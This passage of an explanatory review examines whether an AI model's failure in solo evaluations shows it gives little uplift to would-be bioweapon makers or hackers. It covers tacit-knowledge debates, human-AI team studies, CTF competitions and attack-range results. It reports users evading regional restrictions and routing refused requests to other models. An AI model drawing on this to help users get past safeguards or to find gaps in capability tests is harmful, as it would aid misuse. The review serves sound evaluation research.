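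The published values of U that Vaccaro and colleagues collected range from 0.94 to 2.5. Most come from scores for plans or research tasks, so a U of 2 does not mean that an attack is twice as likely to succeed. U can also fall below 1, whether or not a trial is large enough to distinguish that result from chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

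### The wider argument for testing teams

The call to test people and models together began outside misuse research. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly, to steer AI development towards helping people rather than replacing them. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that benchmarks which pit a model against a person neglect the abilities that make a good partner, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and adapting to someone's expertise. These abilities would also make a model more useful to an attacker, but a test of the model alone may not measure them.

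Kulveit and colleagues regard tests for help with bioweapons as tests of a human–AI team, and write that "focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks". They do not measure the size of this error, and testing the AI alone can also overestimate what the team would achieve. The clinicians reading heart traces with an AI system's help, for example, did worse than the system alone. Underestimation is the greater danger when the model scores poorly alone and the user can already do most of the task.

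Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection about cost with three levels of testing. Developers would use solo benchmarks for quick, cheap screening. While refining a system, they would use stand-ins for human users, such as AI models trained on records of human behaviour. They would keep trials with real participants for systems approaching deployment and for fields in which nobody has yet measured how people and AI perform together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores between human trials. Under either scheme, a failed autonomous test could help a developer decide which human trials to run first, but it would not replace them for a powerful new model nearing release.

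## The case that hands-on skill and materials limit misuse, whatever the model can do

Testing the person and the model together matters most if a capable model could help someone a great deal. Several specialists in biological weapons doubt that it could. They argue that information was never the main obstacle, so even perfect instructions from a model could leave most people unable to make a weapon. Their argument hardly applies to cyberattacks, where software can carry out nearly every step.

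### Why written instructions were not enough

Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied the US, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, using archives and interviews with former US and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, and managing this takes specialised knowledge. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that audiences at his talks almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large-scale attack if the weapons were so easy to make. He had never been happy with his answers and thought Ouagrham-Gormley's book offered a better one.

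Ouagrham-Gormley's later article about AI, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses the Soviet anthrax weapon as an example. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make it until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, they had to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, local conditions and their own expertise, which took three more years of experiments. It took five years to achieve production, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

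The protocols lacked tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice. Ouagrham-Gormley says it exists in several forms, and that no one person can hold them all. Individuals have skills they may not know they are using. A team has knowledge that no single member fully has, and tends to lose it when the members separate. An organisation has habits of working and reasoning that affect how experiments turn out.

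How a programme manages its people therefore matters too. In her 2012 article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley found that the same organisational problems held back large state programmes, South Africa's smaller one and Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes these problems worse because it restricts knowledge sharing. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, she contrasts the US programme before 1969, where scientists could exchange knowledge and work creatively, with the Soviet programme after 1972, which kept knowledge in separate compartments.

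Materials are a further obstacle. Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, compared biological weapons to nuclear ones when he spoke to The Guardian, Digi24 reports. He said any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but would have nowhere to get the uranium. Shortages of materials can also create technical problems. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that export controls force a covert programme to buy from many suppliers, whose equipment may not work together. Its scientists then have to do more experiments, which expose gaps in their knowledge.

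Two 2026 essays by Olvera make a similar case, based on interviews with people who work in laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move a small amount of liquid accurately. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she says AI helps substantially with research and planning, but most of the difficult steps are physical. She calculates that someone with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all.

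That calculation allows only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the chance of completing all seven rises from 1% to 39%. To get those extra attempts, a person has to notice that a step has failed and have enough material to repeat it. Tacit knowledge and materials therefore still limit misuse, but less than they would if each step could be tried only once.

### What this implies for test scores

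Suppose success requires both a sound plan and the physical work to carry it out. If k is a person's chance of getting the plan right and g is their chance of then completing the physical work, their chance of success is k × g. If a model raises k from 0.2 to 1 but leaves g at 0.01, the person's chance of success rises from 0.2% to 1%. More help with planning cannot raise it further, because k is already at its maximum.

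A high score on a written test can therefore overstate uplift. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that recent models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, while leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Yet in a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, novices with access to mid-2025 models did not do significantly better at laboratory work than novices with only the internet. The models in the trial were older than the highest-scoring ones, and poor advice may also have contributed to this result. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect answers.

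If physical work is the bottleneck step, a developer who infers low uplift for novices from a model's failure may be right for the wrong reason, because a model that passed might have given them little uplift too. On this view, uplift is low because g is low, and a test of the model alone does not measure g. A developer who relies on a low g in a safety case needs evidence about laboratory skill and access to materials.

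That evidence can go out of date without any change in the model. Olvera notes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. Governments, meanwhile, can make an attack harder, for instance by tightening the rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

The argument also assumes that the model leaves g unchanged. A model might raise g by helping someone interpret a failed experiment or learn a technique faster. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a model's advice is still only written information, which doesn't give a novice laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust a procedure to local conditions. She accepts that models may help experts diagnose problems, though the experts would still need to test the advice at the bench.

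The Stepnogorsk case supports Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that a fixed protocol is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about a model, which can respond when a user describes what just went wrong. Some of what the visiting team supplied may have been advice of this kind, and some was probably skill that the local staff could learn only by working beside them. The history does not show how much of each the staff needed. Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that people have wrongly predicted since the 1980s that a series of new technologies would remove the need for expertise, but those mistakes don't settle what models can do.

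### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, members of SecureBio published a direct challenge to this argument. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Weak tacit knowledge** is expert judgement that someone could write down, or already has, but that is often hard to find.
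- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is muscle memory and other bodily skill.
- **Communal tacit knowledge** belongs to people who coordinate their expertise, as in practices that a team develops together.

A model could most plausibly supply the weak kind of tacit knowledge, because it can find or reconstruct advice scattered across many sources. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, but criticises analysts who treat all of it that way.

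Jia and colleagues place laboratory skills on a scale from routine execution to expert judgement, but they think it matters more how long a skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it at all.

| Skill | Estimated time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
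| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that a lack of expert judgement holds novices back, but claim that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, a determined person could overcome much of the obstacle by practising for weeks or months. In the calculation above, g would rise with practice, and good information would become more valuable.

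Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, the roughly 7,500 students who engineer biological systems in the annual iGEM competition, and amateurs who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training resources are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

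These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, because most students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The claim about the simplest path and the times in the table are based on the authors' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. The authors leave how AI changes these barriers to a later post, so their argument shows at most that there may be room for uplift.

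SecureBio's scale is consistent with what happened at Stepnogorsk. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to adapt a protocol takes months to years, and the staff at Stepnogorsk spent three years adapting one. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an attacker could not avoid that work, because water, reagents and equipment vary from place to place and the protocol must be adapted to them. Jia and colleagues disagree, because they think the simplest protocols are forgiving enough for a beginner to follow.

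The studies also consider different goals. The Soviet scientists wanted a weapon that an army could use. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise limits its conclusion to militarily useful and mass-casualty weapons. Jia and colleagues focus on whether a novice could complete laboratory protocols for producing a pathogen. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a pathogen is not yet a weapon, and that processing, scaling up and spreading it each require different skills. An attacker with a more modest aim might need fewer of these skills.

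Biological attacks may be rare because the weapons are hard to make or because few capable people want to make them, so their rarity alone does not show that skill and materials limit misuse. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Olvera adds that biological weapons are hard to aim or time, so attackers usually prefer bombs or guns. Programmes that struggled despite strong motives are better evidence of technical difficulty, but they came before today's models and mostly aimed for more than a lone attacker would need.

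### People who already have laboratories

The need for hands-on skill and materials limits misuse least among people who already have them. Suppose a trained scientist with a laboratory has a g of 0.5, instead of the novice's 0.01. A model that raises k from 0.2 to 1 then raises the scientist's chance of success from 10% to 50%, a gain of 40 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the novice.

Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise in such cases, according to Digi24. Pačesa is more sceptical and thinks AI would make little difference to someone who already had the materials and facilities and wanted to cause harm. Both could be right about different groups, since a team with a sound plan gains little from better planning help, while one stuck on a research problem could gain a lot.

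Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence that scientists with laboratory access seek this kind of help. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude, or tried to, for work that could also support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

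One trained researcher planned experiments on avian influenza with Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages. The research group probably had access to virus samples. Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests, limited the work to its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could not do expert-level biology research. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. They were still useful enough for the researcher to keep consulting them, but nobody knows what the researcher would have achieved without them.

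In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft covered the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. It probably saved the applicant time, but writing an application is a small part of such a project. The proposed work also required a high-containment laboratory, which the application said was available.

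In a third case, a platform for virologists sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. How much Claude adds to what such users can do therefore depends partly on how much help they can get elsewhere.

The cases show that some scientists will go to considerable trouble to use these models for sensitive research. They don't show how much the models sped up or improved that research, because Anthropic had no comparison group and saw only part of the work. It also selected the cases as notable and withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check its judgements. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not take the five cases as evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

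Anthropic's classifier largely did not impede the two cases involving venoms and toxins. The company says this was by design, because it built the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were trained researchers working on new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes that verify who the users are.

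## Whether people with a model outperform the model alone

When someone can do a harmful task entirely on a computer, laboratory skill and materials don't limit how much a model can help, so how well people and the model do together matters much more. If people with a model rarely did better than the model alone, the model's failures would be good evidence that its users would fail too. Researchers have compared the two on the same tasks in medicine, biology, programming and hacking. Which does better depends a good deal on whether the person or the model was better at the task to begin with.

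### Who is better at the task alone

The largest early comparison is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them tested older, non-generative AI, so the findings are out of date for current models. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone and AI alone.

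The second average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were better alone, the pair did better than either partner, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. These people gained from working with an AI weaker than themselves, which is evidence that a model with a poor score can help a stronger user.

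One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the same split with the AI's accuracy held constant.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI alone scored the same on both tasks, but that score slightly overestimated how well the human-AI pair would do on hotel reviews and greatly underestimated how well it would do on birds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But the people who were worse at their task gained more from working with the AI, 14 percentage points compared with 9.

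However, an AI that is right 73% of the time has not failed, and the meta-analysis provides little evidence about models that have. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, which even a poor AI often does correctly, but an attacker has to produce something that works. Only 34 of the results came from tasks in which people created content. In those tasks, human-AI pairs outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

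Only three of the experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is how someone stuck on one step might use a model. In those three, the average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis also contains no studies of tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help, which are the tasks where a model's solo failure would be most misleading.

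In the 2026 update, which covers generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI handled different subtasks, the combination did better relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two was better alone. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. In these newer data, people gained little from AI weaker than themselves, so the 0.46 from the older experiments may not hold for current models.

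### Novices using models that know more than they do

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The study defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

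The study had two cohorts. Ten people, most with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using only the internet and using both the internet and the models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one longer task each, either with the models or without them. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a short question to 13 hours for a virology problem in several parts.

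With the models, novices' odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract reports this as "4.16× more accurate", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of accuracies. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with the models did better on seven of the eight task sets.

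The exception was the 13-hour virology problem, on which people with a model scored 53% and the internet-only group scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, which left less for a model to find. Models also gave no measurable help on one of the three coding tasks, where both groups scored zero.

Some novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet. These novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, at 32.5% to 25.3%. The novices had the advantage of more time, with up to 90 minutes per question compared with 15 to 30 for the experts.

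Novices with models usually did worse than the models alone, though not on every task set.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

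On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half as much as the models did alone, even though they had the internet, several models to compare and a tool that searched the web and wrote research reports. The models answered the same kind of question from a single prompt, without worked examples. A model's solo score can therefore overestimate what it will achieve together with someone who mainly needs its knowledge. The uplift can still be large, because these novices could do so little without help.

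The models did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, and adding people helped most there, but the result is weak evidence. The novices attempted only 18 questions, so their 27.8% score corresponds to five correct answers, and one fewer would have put them almost level with the best model. A few participants had also found questions from the exam posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

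The study also shows that a model working alone can score low for reasons unrelated to ability. When Zhang and colleagues gave the virology problem to four models alone, two refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal scored zero. Yet 89.6% of the participants who had models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures may underestimate what a persistent user could get from the same model.

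### People and agents in the same hacking competition

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, a study by researchers at William & Mary and IBM, compared people and agents at a live 24-hour CTF competition on a university campus. Of the 95 entrants, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. The 17 challenges were new, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the solutions during training. Participants could use a chat assistant with access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. Meanwhile, the researchers ran four agents on the same challenges with each of the three models, for a total of 12 configurations.

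The best configuration, a proprietary security agent using Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 in model fees. With the same model, the agent from the Cybench benchmark solved only three. Cybench's agent had a fixed set of tools and could not adapt when something unexpected happened, whereas the better agents could install what they needed. An evaluator who had tested Sonnet 4.5 only with Cybench's agent would have badly underestimated both the model alone and what a person could do with it.

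People and agents had different tools, so the result doesn't show that people made the models worse. The participants discussed the challenges with the assistant and ran the commands themselves, while the agents ran commands directly. Each agent also had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time. For Claude Code, one of the four agents, the researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and reported the best result.

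The competition also does not measure uplift, because the researchers did not assign the assistant at random and had no group that they knew was working without AI. The human scoreboard included entrants outside the study, and the researchers did not record those entrants' conversations with AI. The comparison is useful for seeing how people behave with a model under pressure and who gets the most from it.

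The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 participants. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically took 23 seconds to run it and paste back the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed a sample of the conversations and concluded that participants were essentially acting as an interface between the model and the computer.

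Someone who runs a model's suggestions without much checking is very close to a novice who only relays the model's output, for whom the model's own success rate is an upper limit. But participants with high self-reported expertise also did this. Skilled people may not use their skill, especially when they are short of time.

Participants who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they tried with the assistant and whose outcome the researchers could determine, compared with 27% for those with little experience. The more experienced participants also used deliberate prompting techniques far more often, such as working through a challenge with the assistant in logical steps. Among participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot, 64% achieved medium or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none.

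The researchers conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. That may be right, but they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so people with a high number had also practiced solving security challenges. The groups were also small. Only three people had at least intermediate hacking knowledge and little AI experience, and two of them solved one challenge or none.

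One participant with no hacking experience asked the assistant a series of questions, used the answers to set it new tasks and solved several challenges. They later said they could not have solved some of them without the assistant. This uplift is self-reported and has no measured baseline, but it suggests that even a complete novice can soon do more than pass information between the model and the task.

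### Tasks that the agents failed

All 12 configurations failed the same five challenges. The published success rates imply that 43 human teams took part, that no team solved three of these five challenges, and that one team solved each of the other two. Some people can therefore do tasks that every tested agent failed, but very few did so at this competition.

The researchers identify reverse engineering, working out how a program operates without its source code, as the category where people did better than agents. They report that agents' success rate was 10.47 percentage points lower, but that figure is the sum of the differences on three challenges. On average, human teams solved about 20% of the challenges and agents about 17%. The agents' average also includes some very weak configurations, and the two best solved two of the three challenges. The evidence that people are better at this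 kind of task is therefore weaker than the reported gap suggests.

The conversations give a better idea of what a capable person can add. One of the hardest challenges required participants to recover hidden data from the software of an unfamiliar hardware device. One team made no progress with the assistant, much like two of the agents. A second team added its own observations and pointed questions and solved the whole first part, getting further than any agent. On an easier programming challenge, the second team gave the assistant only the original instructions and did no better than the agents. This team got more from the assistant when it contributed its own knowledge, but two challenges are too few to tell how often this happens.

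The researchers also asked the best agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time watching it work and stepping in where necessary. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. On one of the two, the agent had originally used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the program. The agent did most of the remaining work.

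This is the competition's most direct evidence that a skilled person can succeed with an agent that fails alone, but it does not show how much of the success came from the person. The developers knew their agent unusually well, and the researchers did not rerun the agent alone with the same extra time and the missing file. They also did not test whether the developers could have solved the two challenges without the agent. The result therefore shows that the developers and the agent together outperformed the agent alone, but not that the agent gave the developers any uplift.

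### Which users a solo score misjudges

A well-built agent's score is more likely to overstate than understate how well a novice would do with the model, if the novice mostly passes on its output. The molecular biology results and the pasted hacking challenges both support this, so the agent's failure is some evidence that such a novice will fail too. It is weaker evidence if the novice learns from the model as they go, or if the agent failed because of refusals or poor tools.

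If a model is better than a skilled user, the two together will also tend to do worse than the model alone. The user may still gain a lot from the model. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with a stronger AI did 0.74 standard deviations better than people working alone.

A model's solo score is most likely to understate what a skilled user could achieve with it when the model fails at something the user can do or recognise. This happened in the bird experiment, the firmware challenge and the two challenges that the developers rescued. It is also the situation in which developers most need to know whether a failed test is reassuring, but the evidence here is thinnest, because the meta-analyses disagree about whether people gain from a weaker AI and the competition offers only a handful of examples.

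An experiment could settle much of this by giving skilled users and an agent the same model and testing both on tasks that the model fails alone. In cybersecurity, the users might be professional security testers working on simulated targets. Researchers would randomly assign them to work with the model or with ordinary tools only. The agent would attempt the same tasks with the same software, files and time, so that better access or more time could not be mistaken for a person's contribution.

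A model sometimes fails a task by chance and would succeed on another try. If the researchers picked tasks from one round of failures and never ran the agent again, they might credit people with successes that the model would eventually have had alone. They could avoid this by using one set of attempts to select the tasks and a fresh set to measure the agent.

The programming experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to this, but they designed its tasks so that people would benefit from AI. A fairer test of whether a model's failure on its own implies no uplift would use every task that the model failed in a normal safety evaluation, whether or not anyone expected collaboration to help.

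Such a study would also need more people than most uplift studies have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 20% to 35%, researchers would need about 135 independent attempts in each group, and more if each participant made several. If skilled users with the model did no better than those without it, and the confidence interval excluded any gain large enough to matter, developers would have good reason to treat the model's failure alone on those tasks as a sign of low uplift even for skilled attackers. If skilled users did clearly better with the model, its failure alone would be reassuring only about users who have little to add.

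## Whether a person can repair the faults that make an agent fail

The help a user has to supply depends on why the agent failed. Sometimes the agent lacks knowledge of the field, such as how to recognise a weakness in a program or the mathematics needed to break a cipher. In other cases it knows enough but repeats a command that has already failed, forgets what it found an hour earlier, waits for a frozen program, misreads a screen or stops before the work is done. These general agent faults can occur in any long task, whether the agent is attacking a network or booking a flight.

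A person can often repair an agent fault with a single remark, whereas only someone who has the missing knowledge can fill a gap in what the model knows. An agent chooses each step by reading a record of its earlier steps, so a false belief or a string of identical failures in that record tends to shape what it does next. Someone watching can see that it has tried the same thing five times and tell it to stop. That can be enough because the agent can already do the next step and only needs to get back to a point where it will try.

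Suppose two agents attempt a 30-step attack. One lacks the knowledge needed for step 12, so it always fails. The other has the knowledge for every step but has a 10% chance of getting stuck at each, so it finishes about 4% of the time. In ten runs, it has a 65% chance of never finishing, in which case both agents score zero. Now suppose someone with no knowledge of hacking watches the runs and frees the agent four times out of five when it gets stuck. The first agent still never finishes, but the second finishes about 55% of the time.

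If a user can notice faults that the model misses, the case for relying on a failed test is weaker, even when that user is a novice. A novice who only relays a model's output cannot do better than the model alone, but one who notices that a program has frozen might. Such a novice would have had almost no chance without the model, so nearly all of their success would be uplift.

Some failures fall between the two causes. An agent may continue as though a failed login had worked. An experienced hacker would notice the error at once, but a novice might not.

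### Scores with and without guidance

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested whether guidance helps agents finish tasks they otherwise fail. It ran eight models on 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, with and without guidance. Unguided agents had up to 15 steps to find the flag, while guided agents answered a series of questions leading up to it, with up to five steps per question. The table shows four of the models, all from 2024.

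| Model | Flags found without guidance | Flags found with guidance | Guiding questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Guidance raised the total across all eight models from 31 flags to only 35, out of a possible 320. If the agents had failed mainly because they lost track of what to do next, guidance should have helped more. The hardest task took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and no model could complete it even when the guidance named the technique to use. This also suggests that the models lacked knowledge or skill.

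Guidance did not repair every agent fault. The agent kept only its instructions and its last three steps in memory, so it could still forget earlier findings, and it had only five steps for the final question. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a more flexible terminal and counted the best of three attempts, guidance raised its score from 8 tasks to 11. One of those 11 tasks had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

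The questions also revealed facts. In one task, the agent had to say which file contained a weakness, and the next question named the file. An agent that improved with guidance might therefore have benefited from the direction or the information it provided.

A person's help made a much larger difference in another test. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared an autonomous agent with one that a person could assist on 33 simulated targets. The autonomous agent broke into 7 and the assisted agent into 21. The gap was widest on the 11 targets with publicly known, real-world vulnerabilities, where the autonomous agent broke into 1 and the assisted agent into 8.

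The researchers chose only real-world vulnerabilities for which Metasploit, a standard hacking toolkit, contained a working exploit, and they installed Metasploit on the agent's computer. The autonomous agent therefore only had to find the right existing exploit and use it properly. Its ten failures could still reflect missing knowledge, since it might not have recognised which vulnerability it faced. A person could have helped by naming the vulnerability or by keeping the agent on course, and the scores don't distinguish between these forms of help.

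### Competitions that allow different amounts of human help

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working in a 2025 CTF competition with 16 challenges. Seventeen teams directed a model by hand and solved 2.7 challenges on average, although the paper's counts for each challenge imply 3.2. Two teams let an agent work without intervention and averaged 5.5. Three hybrid teams, which let an agent do much of the work and stepped in selectively to unblock it, averaged 7.7.

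The hybrid teams did best in reverse engineering, with 4 of 9 possible solves against none of 6 for the autonomous agents. The autonomous agents did better on web challenges, with 3 of 6 against 3 of 9 for the hybrid teams. These results fit the idea that occasional human help can rescue an agent, but the two groups had only five teams in total. Xi and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because teams that built more autonomous systems probably also had more security experience and engineering skill.

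Xi and colleagues also had to decide what help would invalidate an autonomous run. They rejected one run in which a person had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit and how, because they could no longer tell what the agent had discovered for itself. An evaluator studying repairs faces the same difficulty, since a remark such as "your last command failed" adds far less than a description of the solution does.

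In the campus competition described earlier, the developers who rescued their agent gave it both kinds of help. Supplying the file that the agent could not reach required no expertise, but telling it to read a program's code required some. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* recommends a similar arrangement, in which the agent does most of the work and people give occasional direction and check results. But people can also introduce faults. In the study, the main obstacle was often that participants wrote poor prompts or left out context, and agents that wrote their own prompts avoided this problem.

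### How much work a failed attempt leaves

A person can also complete an agent's unfinished work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a rough idea of how long this takes in ordinary software development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the original developers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, 4 that had passed the tests and 11 that had failed, and judged that none was ready to use.

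METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's attempt usable, or 26 minutes if the attempt had passed the tests. That works out to about 48 minutes for a failed attempt. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average, so even failed attempts might have saved someone about half an hour.

All 11 failed attempts were missing some core functionality. Most of the 15 attempts also had inadequate tests, poor documentation or formatting errors. METR notes that each fault might be easy to fix, for instance by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation, though every attempt had at least three kinds of fault. An attacker could ignore many of these, because an exploit needs no documentation. If the failed attempts needed as much tidying as the successful ones, repairing the core functionality would have taken only about 20 minutes.

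These times are rough estimates that METR's reviewers made without doing the repairs. METR had also found in a randomised trial that AI tools slowed experienced developers on work of this kind. A person has to read and understand an agent's code before fixing it, and may spend time on an attempt that turns out to be useless. The reviewers' study therefore shows that failed attempts can contain valuable work, but not that people will save time by using them.

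The automatic tests probably rejected little finished work. In a later study of a different set of coding tasks, METR (2026) asked project maintainers to check 31 patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the automatic grader had rejected valid work. A failed test usually meant the task was unfinished, but it did not show how much work was left.

### Partial progress through a 32-step attack

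The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how far a model gets in The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts.

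Opus 4.6's result shows that it could do a substantial part of an intrusion without help. A person who took over at that point would start with the access and information the model had obtained. A second AI system might benefit too. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model save time and money by building on what another had done to the same target.

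However, a model that completes half the steps has not necessarily done half the work, because the remaining steps may be the hard ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which include reverse engineering as well as more routine exploration. At a 2025 competition run by Airbnb, Anthropic found that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more over the next two days, so a forecast based on the first hour would have been far too optimistic.

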